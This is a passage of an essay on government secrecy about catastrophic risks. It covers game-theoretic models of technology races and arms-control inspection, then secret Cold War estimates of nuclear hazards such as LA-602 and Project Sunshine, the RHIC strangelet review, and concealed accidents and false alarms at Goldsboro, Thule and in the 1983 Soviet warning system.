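Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, so that each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and let µ be 2. Their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner keeps a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is only 0.2 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. If the capabilities are instead 1.6 and 0.4, publicity reduces the risk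 from 20% to zero, because the leader can see that it is far enough ahead to be completely safe and still win.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

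Under secrecy, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are closely matched. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter of its earlier level under secrecy, but only to a little over half when capabilities are public.

In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, the order reverses, and openness between rivals is safer than secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues also note that keeping knowledge secret can damage trust, which makes it harder for teams to agree to slow down. A government that wants to use secrecy for safety mostly can't create the conditions in the safest column, because it can hide its capability from a rival much more easily than from itself.

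### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the earlier model returns.

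The case for secrecy is weaker when luck affects who wins the race. Total ignorance is still at least as safe as each state knowing only its own capability, but making capabilities public is safer than keeping them secret unless the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, secrecy becomes the safer policy when decisiveness rises above about 6. Below that, two evenly matched states have less reason to cut corners, because a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. Publicity still has the advantage that a weak state can see when it is too far behind to bother racing.

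The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm secrecy can do. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, a public launch that revealed a close rival and started the space race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody measured decisiveness in either race. The model also takes the level of secrecy as given, although a real government can choose what to reveal.

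Rivals may be able to trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a technological competition in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for coming first is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is within certain limits.

### Inspectors who see too much

Khrushchev could not have expected Washington to believe him if he had simply announced his true number of missiles. Credible disclosure usually requires inspection, and inspectors see more than what they came to verify. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this extra exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

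In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. But the inspections mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own arms. This is the security requirement. If τ is the probability that monitoring detects secret arming, a workable deal needs

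τ(minimum to deter cheating) ≤ τ ≤ τ(maximum that is still safe).

Suppose that deterring cheating takes a 70% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching it would also expose the state's air defences. No deal is possible, even though one would save both sides money and perhaps avoid a war. Deterrence takes a higher chance of detection when a state could arm quickly or gain a lot by doing so. When the inspected sites hold other secrets, the highest chance of detection the state can accept is lower. A ban on producing bomb fuel is therefore easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the fuel plants are large and few, while the weapons work could take place on many military bases.

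Iraq is their clearest case. It had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

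A government that turns inspectors away may have a real security reason and no forbidden weapons. Defenders of secrecy can fairly cite Iraq as an example, though obstructing inspectors didn't save the regime. Coe and Vaynman also find agreements that avoided the problem. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit large warships because spies could count them without inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead rivals to accept arms control.

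### Rivals and residents

None of these models covers the analyst's estimate or the people near the range. In the race models, a government discloses its capability to a competitor. Everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is, because the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The people who would die aren't players in the game, so they can't move away, sue or vote against the project. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a government also discloses to a rival state, through that state's inspectors.

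A small change to the first model shows that hiding hazards can have a different effect from hiding capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If they understand the danger, each keeps a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If instead both believe that each reduction in safety adds only half as much risk as it really does, both abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. Telling them the true size of the hazard would halve the risk, even in a race where telling them about each other's capabilities would raise it. This extension is invented and covers only one case, but it shows that the published results can't justify hiding hazards.

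The two kinds of disclosure can still happen in the same document. If an agency publishes an estimate of the risk from a weapon test planned for next spring, residents learn about the danger and a rival government learns that the weapon is nearly ready. If the rival hadn't known, it could neglect safety to catch up, and the residents might face a larger danger from the race than from the test. To justify secrecy, the agency would need to show that the rival didn't already know. If foreign satellites have photographed the construction of the test stand for a year, publishing a risk estimate of one in two hundred reveals very little to the rival, and residents still have time to leave.

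## Secret calculations of worldwide danger from nuclear weapons

American weapons scientists secretly estimated whether their bombs could end human life. They worried at first that a single explosion might set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere, and later that many explosions might poison it with radioactivity. Several of these estimates are now public, so historians can compare them with what the government told people at the time.

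### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, in the air or the sea. If each reaction released enough heat to cause more, fusion would spread until the fuel ran out. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who later that year kept the Chicago reactor secret from his university's president. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that several physicists did the calculations and found ignition "incredibly impossible".

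Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who became a critic of the bomb, later wrote that there was no evidence the scientists had told civilian leaders about the question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In Germany, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg a similar question and got no definite answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the idea of the Earth turning into a glowing star. If Ellsberg is right, Hitler may have heard more about this danger than Roosevelt did. Germany had already mostly given up on a bomb for practical reasons, so Speer's account isn't evidence that the warning changed anything.

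The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the whole world or only the state. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected a quick flash. When the light lasted for seconds, he briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire.

In August 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain.

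Air is mostly nitrogen, and the reaction they feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV. (An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a convenient unit of energy for single particles, and physicists also use it for very high temperatures.) Each second, the energy produced for each nitrogen nucleus in the hot air is then

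½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and *v* is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The cross section *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas, and the factor of one half accounts for each reaction using up two nuclei. In their most pessimistic version, the three physicists set *σ* at 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, or two barns, as if every collision between nuclei caused a reaction. At a temperature of 10 MeV, about 116 billion degrees, the formula gives roughly 1.3 million MeV per nucleus per second.

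The hot air also loses energy. At such temperatures electrons fly free of their atoms, and when they swerve past nuclei they give off radiation, which escapes because the air is transparent to it. The report's "safety factor" compares the two rates:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second.

The factor is the rate at which the air loses heat divided by the rate at which the reactions heat it. If it is above 1, the fire goes out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the temperature rises, reaching its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV.

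That margin is small, but no bomb of the time could heat a large enough volume to anywhere near the necessary temperature. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres through air before losing their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius. The sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV takes about 6 × 10³² MeV. Complete fission of a kilogram of plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The bomb would therefore have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of plutonium even if all its energy went into the nuclei, and the three physicists thought that at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that works through the report, reaches the same figure. According to the essay, the real cross section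 probably never exceeds one barn, which would raise the lowest safety factor above 3.

The report still ends hesitantly. It says that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would escape as radiation. Even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but leaves open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some other way. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and good experiments were lacking.

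### Bethe's article and the three in a million

The public learned LA-602's conclusion before the report itself was available. Early in 1946 the US military was preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for running even a slight risk of "such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He also feared a public reaction against science if people later found out that the safety argument had been flimsy. On March 15 Bethe published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", arguing that neither could.

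LA-602 came five months later and stayed secret until February 2, 1973, according to the references in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter by the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. On the same day the government declassified a 1952 study of the problem by the physicist Gregory Breit. Officials therefore hid the size of the margin and how sure the authors were of it, but not the question or the answer.

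Some of this secrecy had an ordinary military reason. The report discusses hydrogen bombs, and President Truman didn't announce until 1950 that the United States was developing one. This can't explain why the safety factor of 1.6 stayed secret for another 23 years, but that may be simply because Restricted Data has no expiry date.

In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* magazine, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin* and warned that a bomb could still ignite the air or the oceans.

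Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. LA-602 partly supports him, because it calculates a ratio of energies, and a ratio of 1.6 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of disaster. The figure of three in a million looks more like a limit Compton set than a calculated result. But Bethe's denial in the 1970s was firmer than anything his colleagues were willing to write in 1946, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

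Dudley's article led the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the weapons programme, to ask Livermore to check again. Batzel's staff modelled a 375-megaton explosion, far larger than any real bomb, and assumed nitrogen was much more reactive than measurements allowed. The reactions in the air stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy. For the sea, the staff assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. The reactions then added only 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source. They did not spread even in a model sea of pure heavy water.

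Inside Science calls Batzel's letter classified, but the cover of the released copy describes it as an informal report for internal or limited distribution, so Livermore may have withheld it without classifying it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a fuller analysis in a physics journal. They found that igniting the sea would require about twenty times as much deuterium as it contains and a bomb of twenty million megatons.

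### Poisoning the whole Earth

In 1945 scientists at Los Alamos also estimated how many bombs would make the atmosphere deadly. They had in mind the "Super", now called the hydrogen bomb, which they believed they could build as large as 100 megatons, roughly five thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. They estimated that it would take between 10 and 100 Supers to wipe out humanity. Business Insider's *Here's how many 'super nukes' American scientists thought it would take to destroy the world in 1945* quotes them as writing that "the most world-wide destruction could come from radioactive poisons." Gizmodo's *In 1945, Scientists Calculated How Many Nukes Could Destroy The World* reports that the historian Alex Wellerstein obtained the estimate only after it was declassified decades later.

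The next estimate was much more reassuring. Frederick Reines, a Los Alamos physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for detecting the neutrino, estimated how many Nagasaki-type bombs would give everyone on Earth a lethal dose of radiation, which he put at about 500 roentgens. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947) assumed that the debris would mix evenly through a layer of air, and calculated the gamma rays reaching the ground. Reines ignored beta rays, plutonium and the radioactivity that a bomb creates in nearby soil, and he thought the result was accurate to within a factor of 20.

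Reines's main finding was that the danger was remote. In the cases he considered realistic, the debris stayed well above the ground and the air below shielded people from it. Killing everyone would then take so many bombs that it would amount to assigning them to individual people. Stamps on the report record declassification reviews in January and June 2024, seventy-seven years after he wrote it. Given his finding, the government seems unlikely to have kept the report secret to hide a danger.

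Reines and the 1945 scientists seem to disagree wildly, but much of the gap comes from the size of the bombs and from where the debris ends up. Suppose it settles evenly on the ground instead of floating overhead. By standard fallout figures, debris from one kiloton of fission on each square mile gives a person in the open roughly 15,000 roentgens in total, counting from an hour after the explosion. A dose of 500 roentgens needs a thirtieth of that. The Earth's surface covers about 197 million square miles, so the total is

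197 million × 1/30 ≈ 6.6 million kilotons, or 6,600 megatons.

That is 66 Supers of 100 megatons each, if all their energy comes from fission, or more than 300,000 Nagasaki bombs. The true number would be higher in a real war because much of the debris would decay before it landed. Still, the rough figure falls within the 1945 range, which suggests that the earlier scientists weren't careless.

Meanwhile, Teller was warning the public. Radioactivity from the Bikini tests had reached the United States within about a week and was harmless, but Time's *The New Improved Attack* quotes him as writing that "the whole of the United States would be endangered" if bombs released a hundred thousand or a million times as much off the Pacific coast. He added that if an attacker released too much, the same wind might carry it on to poison the attacker's own country. Magazine readers therefore got a more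 alarming picture than officials with access to Reines's report.

### Bones and strontium

Reines had considered only radiation from outside the body. Food turned out to be a more likely route for worldwide harm. Strontium-90, a fission product, behaves chemically like calcium. It passes from soil to grass to milk and ends up in bones, especially those of growing children, where it stays for years.

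The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme in 1947, studied long-range fallout in a secret effort called Project Gabriel, which began in 1949. Project Sunshine followed in 1953 and concentrated on strontium-90. A calculation in the project's records shows how the scientists reasoned. About 4 milligrams of strontium-90 per square mile of soil would bring the people living off that soil to the limit then considered safe. Over the Earth's 200 million square miles this comes to 800 kilograms. A megaton of fission makes about one kilogram, so the world could reach the limit after about 800 megatons. The figure assumed an even spread, no decay, and soil that passed on all of its strontium. It was a limit for safe exposure and said nothing about the end of human life. (All the atmospheric tests that countries have carried out add up to roughly 190 megatons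 of fission.)

To check such numbers, the AEC needed samples of soil, milk and human bone from many countries, but it said that secrecy limited its sampling. Because the purpose of Sunshine was secret, its staff gave foreign doctors a cover story that they wanted the bones of stillborn babies to measure natural radium. In January 1955 Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, told a closed meeting that anyone who could do "a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country.

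There had also been too few nuclear explosions to show where debris would go. In *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons*, Sunshine's main report, the project's scientists wrote that it would be surprising if tests to date gave "a statistically reliable distribution of the debris". A representative sample would have required many more tests, in many parts of the world. The scientists thought their existing measurements could be useful only if related to the movements of the atmosphere.

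The public heard much less about these uncertainties. On March 1, 1954, Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ten days later the AEC announced that some Americans and islanders had received "some radioactivity", that there were no burns and that all were well. Many of the islanders later developed radiation burns, and one of the fishermen died that September. At the end of March the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the small rise in radiation in the United States was far below any harmful level.

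Strauss's statement was roughly in line with the secret estimates, because the tests had by then released a few tens of megatons, well short of Sunshine's figure of 800. The AEC was much slower to explain what fallout does near an explosion. It did not disclose until February 1955 that Bravo had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed shelter or evacuation to survive. Civil defence planners in American cities had needed this information for almost a year.

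Officials could also have reasonably defended the delay on the grounds that the severity of the fallout was a clue to how the bomb worked. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used Japanese measurements of an unusual uranium isotope in the ash from the Japanese boat to work out that much of the bomb's energy came from fission in an outer layer of ordinary uranium. But Japanese laboratories had the ash within weeks. Since foreign experts already had the clue, the AEC's silence after that only kept Americans from learning of the danger.

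By June 1956 Libby was publishing on strontium fallout in an open scientific journal, so Sunshine's secrecy delayed public knowledge of this hazard by about three years, compared with a delay of seventy-seven years for Reines's reassuring result.

These estimates hardly covered the danger to the world's climate. Participants at the Sunshine conference raised the possibility that dust from large explosions would dim sunlight and affect the weather, and they suggested a comparison with the eruption of Krakatoa. Smoke from burning cities is probably the greater threat to the climate, and Paul Crutzen and John Birks published the first estimate of it in 1982. The war planners Eden describes left fire out of their damage calculations, so they had little reason to ask how much smoke the fires would make. In the Gizmodo article, Wellerstein says that today's arsenals probably couldn't irradiate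 the whole planet, and that he worries more about the carbon that even a limited war would throw into the air.

### When the secret calculation was wrong

Castle Bravo also produced about 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 5. Experienced observers 50 miles away briefly thought something had happened to the atmosphere itself, according to *Re: Igniting the atmosphere ref* (Clark, 2001), a mailing-list post that retells stories from a memoir by Bernard O'Keefe, who saw most of the American tests.

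The designers had made a mistake about lithium. Bravo's fuel combined deuterium with two forms of lithium, about 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a sufficiently fast neutron splits it as well:

neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + neutron.

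The reaction produces extra tritium and releases a neutron. Additional fusion then produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. More than half of the lithium therefore added to the explosion, although the designers had not expected it to.

There is little evidence that secrecy caused the mistake, although only a small group could check the design. A laboratory working openly might have missed the same reaction, and nobody has shown that a particular outsider would have caught it. Another bomb in the same series, which Livermore designed to yield about a megaton, produced only about a tenth of that. Errors in both directions suggest poor understanding of a new technology more than a habit of playing down danger.

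Bravo still matters for judging LA-602, because its designers had overlooked a reaction, and the 1946 report had left room for just such an oversight when it mentioned some other way for the air to burn. The probability of a disaster depends partly on whether the safety argument itself is sound:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

In a hypothetical example, a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the real chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The total chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw, so asking more people to look for mistakes would help much more than refining the calculation.

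LA-602 left more room for error than the Bravo forecast. It was meant to set an upper limit, so its estimates could be wrong by a good deal in the direction it had allowed for without changing its conclusion. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, and they didn't exaggerate the reactions they doubted.

Sunshine is a better example of open science correcting secret work. The 1953 report assumed that one megaton was enough to put one millicurie (a unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 on each square mile of the Earth. *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* later appeared with a preface that revised this figure, citing a 1955 paper on strontium's half-life in a Canadian journal and Libby's own 1956 article. Strontium-90 decays more slowly than the secret report had assumed, and fission makes less of it. Taken alone, both corrections made the hazard look smaller.

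### The Brookhaven review and the case for secret candour

In 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to start its heavy-ion collider, some people worried that colliding gold nuclei might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If it were stable and had the right electric charge, it might absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review this and other disaster scenarios, and they published their report. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had mentioned strangelets in a letter to a magazine, and another, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider.

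The reviewers argued from theory that a dangerous strangelet was extremely unlikely. They also pointed out that heavy nuclei from space have struck the Moon for billions of years at energies like the collider's without destroying it. The comparison isn't exact, because whatever a cosmic ray creates on the Moon is moving very fast and might break up in the rock, whereas some of the collider's products would be almost at rest. In a separate paper, Arnon Dar and colleagues looked for signs that strangelets from collisions in space had destroyed stars, and concluded that "beyond reasonable doubt" the experiments would not endanger the planet.

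Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected to how these authors judged a small risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he multiplied their upper limits on its probability by the number of people who would die. Dar's main limit was a chance of two in a hundred million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000. These are upper limits, and the real risk may have been zero. But no agency would normally approve an experiment if the best available evidence only ruled out more than 60,000 expected deaths.

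Kent acknowledges that the reviewers also had theoretical reasons for confidence, which they found compelling. He notes that at first they too had treated the evidence from space as enough reassurance by itself. They relied more on theory in the later version of their report. A critic with no connection to the laboratory could find this weakness because the calculations were public, although the collider still started in 2000.

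Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, drew the opposite lesson in June 2008. A summary of his post, *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, describes LA-602 as a genuine discussion of the risk and the Brookhaven review as public relations. He thought modern scientists "can't admit a single particle of uncertain danger" without risking their funding. He suggested getting an honest assessment by classifying the whole project, writing the report for scientists, and keeping it from the public for fifty years.

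He had a point about tone. LA-602 discussed its smallest margin openly and asked for more research, while the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance". The discussion under his post, headed *"History is always for someone and for some purpose"*, quotes a remark that Wilczek had to join the panel "to pay the wages of his sin", meaning his letter. Scientists who saw that might well decide not to raise future concerns.

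The comparison is weak evidence for secrecy, however, because the two reports differed in many other ways. One commenter, Tyrrell, pointed out that Teller's group could mention remaining risks because the military would fund its work anyway. LA-602 also appeared after the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, so expressing doubt in the report could not have delayed them. The Brookhaven reviewers wrote before the collider started, when expressing doubt might have stopped it.

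Among other documents on the same hazards, the secret ones were not consistently more candid than the public ones. Reines, writing in secret, put his uncertainty at a factor of 20, and Sunshine's scientists admitted that their debris data were poor. But the Manhattan Project's secret history said that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, and Batzel's internal letter called ignition "completely impossible" and mocked Dudley's physics. Kent's published work was at least as frank as LA-602.

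Another commenter objected that even if a secret review gave an honest answer, the people at risk would never hear it, so a committee would have to decide for them in secret whether the risk was worth taking. The commenter added that the committee's members might have spent years getting the project approved, and keeping their report secret would not make them less attached to it.

Teller's writing provides a closer comparison because the author and the hazard are the same. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a Super igniting the atmosphere. Ten months later he co-wrote LA-602. LA-602 described ignition as a distant possibility and called for further work. Both documents were internal, but the letter went into the files of the committee advising the government on atomic policy, while the report was for physicists who could check the mathematics.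 This supports Yudkowsky's advice to write for experts, and suggests that the choice of readers mattered more than classification.

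## Nuclear accidents and false alarms kept from the public

The atmosphere never caught fire, so the Los Alamos scientists had no disaster to explain. After an accident, however, the public usually knows that something has happened. During the Cold War, governments often admitted that an accident had happened but hid how close it had come to causing something much worse.

### One switch in North Carolina

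Soon after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew members. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, fell from the plane.

A crew normally had to take several deliberate steps before a Mark 39 bomb could explode, but the crash at Goldsboro carried out most of them. As the bomb bay twisted, lanyards pulled the safety pins out of one bomb, and its generator began supplying power as it dropped away. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. A separate switch, which needed a 28-volt signal from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and prevented the explosion.

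The other bomb's parachute failed, so the timer never started its high-voltage battery and the bomb was not close to exploding. But the impact turned its safety switch to "armed", which showed that a crash could defeat the safeguard that had saved the first bomb, according to *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that requests and publishes government records. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) quotes engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' arming systems, who mention some 30 other incidents in which such switches operated by accident. He estimates that an explosion could have spread fatal fallout over nearly a thousand square miles.

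Sandia's investigators worked most of this out within weeks. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told a closed meeting in January 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". A Pentagon spokesman told the public that the bomb was unarmed and could not explode.

A garbled version of the truth leaked in 1962, when the physicist Ralph Lapp claimed in a book that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed and greatly overstated its yield. Parker Jones, who ran Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, corrected him in a secret 1969 memo. Jones counted four devices, of which three had failed. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* explains that the break-up of the aircraft disabled two of them and the fall set off the third. Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a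 catastrophe. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request, and a British newspaper published it in September 2013, as the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) reported.

A saboteur could have used a description of the switch, which controlled other American bombs as well as the Mark 39. Knowing only that three of the four safeguards had failed would have given him almost no help, and the Mark 39 had left service by the time Jones wrote. A 1959 Sandia study suggests why officials might still have feared publicity. It listed public and diplomatic reactions among the consequences of an accidental nuclear explosion, and said they would lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Its author was arguing for preventing accidents, not hiding them, but a near miss could have provoked some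 of the same reactions.

The redactions also caused confusion. When the National Security Archive published Sandia's 1961 analysis with large parts blacked out, the Archive's editor at first thought the bomb without a parachute had come closer to exploding. He corrected this two days later, after hearing from Schlosser. A much fuller version came out in 2021, and the National Security Archive (2022) found that it confirmed Jones's conclusion about the switch.

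### Denmark's two nuclear policies

On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out aboard a B-52 over Greenland, and six of its seven crew escaped before it crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off, scattering plutonium across the ice but causing no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon announced the next day that the aircraft had been carrying nuclear weapons, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history of US foreign relations.

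The announcement was awkward for Denmark, which governed Greenland, banned nuclear weapons from its territory and was about to hold an election. Within hours, the Danish foreign minister said there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that he assumed no American aircraft carried them over it. The prime minister made a similar statement. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had "diverted" to Thule in an emergency, and Kristensen reports in *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale* that this became the official story. The bomber had actually been circling Thule on a secret mission to watch the base's radar, which was built to detect a Soviet missile attack. Nuclear-armed bombers had been crossing Greenland at least twice a day for years.

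In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Danish Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he wanted to know before nuclear weapons went to the base at Thule. Hansen replied in a note, with one copy for each side, that he had no comment because Washington had presented no concrete plan. He insisted that there be no publicity "now or later", according to the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, a 1968 document once classified Top Secret. American officials took his lack of comment as Danish consent. Four hydrogen bombs arrived a few months later and stayed for most of 1958, and the base held 48 nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles from December 1959 until 1965.

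This was a very deep secret in Pozen's sense. After the crash, neither the State Department nor the embassy could find a copy of Hansen's note. An American assistant secretary then read a summary of the arrangement to the Danish ambassador, who sent it to Copenhagen. From late January 1968, some Danish officials knew that the public assurances had been wrong. Others had foreseen the problem in 1964, when a bomber carrying two nuclear weapons crashed in Maryland. After that crash, the senior Danish official for Greenland and the American ambassador discussed what might follow a similar one at Thule. The ambassador suggested a reassuring statement for Denmark to make afterwards, and the Danish official didn't object.

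In 1993 declassified Air Force records revealed the routine flights, and former workers at Thule, who feared that the clean-up had made them ill, pressed for answers. In June 1995 the Danish government published an account that blamed Hansen. The foreign minister then assured reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland. Within days the United States told him by letter that some had been, and his government made the letter public. A study published in 1997 concluded that Danish governments had a public policy of banning nuclear weapons but secretly accepted them.

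The United States had a reasonable argument for refusing to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons anywhere. If it denied having them at some bases, its silence about others would reveal where they were. This argument is much weaker for the weapons in Greenland, which were removed in 1965. Yet in 1999 the office of the defence secretary deleted every reference to Greenland from a history of nuclear deployments, while the Air Force released a list that included Thule and the types of bomb stored there. Air Force officials told Kristensen that such decisions depended on who processed the request.

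Some of the Thule secrets did protect bomb designs, but keeping them made a true official account look false. For decades, Danish journalists and later the BBC reported that one of the four bombs might still lie on the seabed. *The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen, 2009), a study for the Danish foreign minister, found that all four had broken up. The Americans had been searching the seabed for a uranium part the size of a short rod. Sceptics had assumed that the four bombs held about 24 kilograms of plutonium, of which the authorities could account for only six. Christensen found handwritten minutes from 1968 that implied the bombs held about 7.5 kilograms in total. Officials could reasonably withhold this figure because it was design information, but without it outsiders could not check their claim.

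### Two scares in the autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had shown nothing. Investigators found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

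Petrov's superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log. He thought rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded Soviet missile-defence forces, disclosed it.

This secret had military value because an American planner who knew when the satellites were likely to fail could have tried to exploit the weakness. But Americans were also among those most at risk from a Soviet false alarm, so their government had a strong interest in seeing the fault repaired. Moscow could have warned Washington that its system had failed without saying how, though it would have had to trust Washington not to take advantage.

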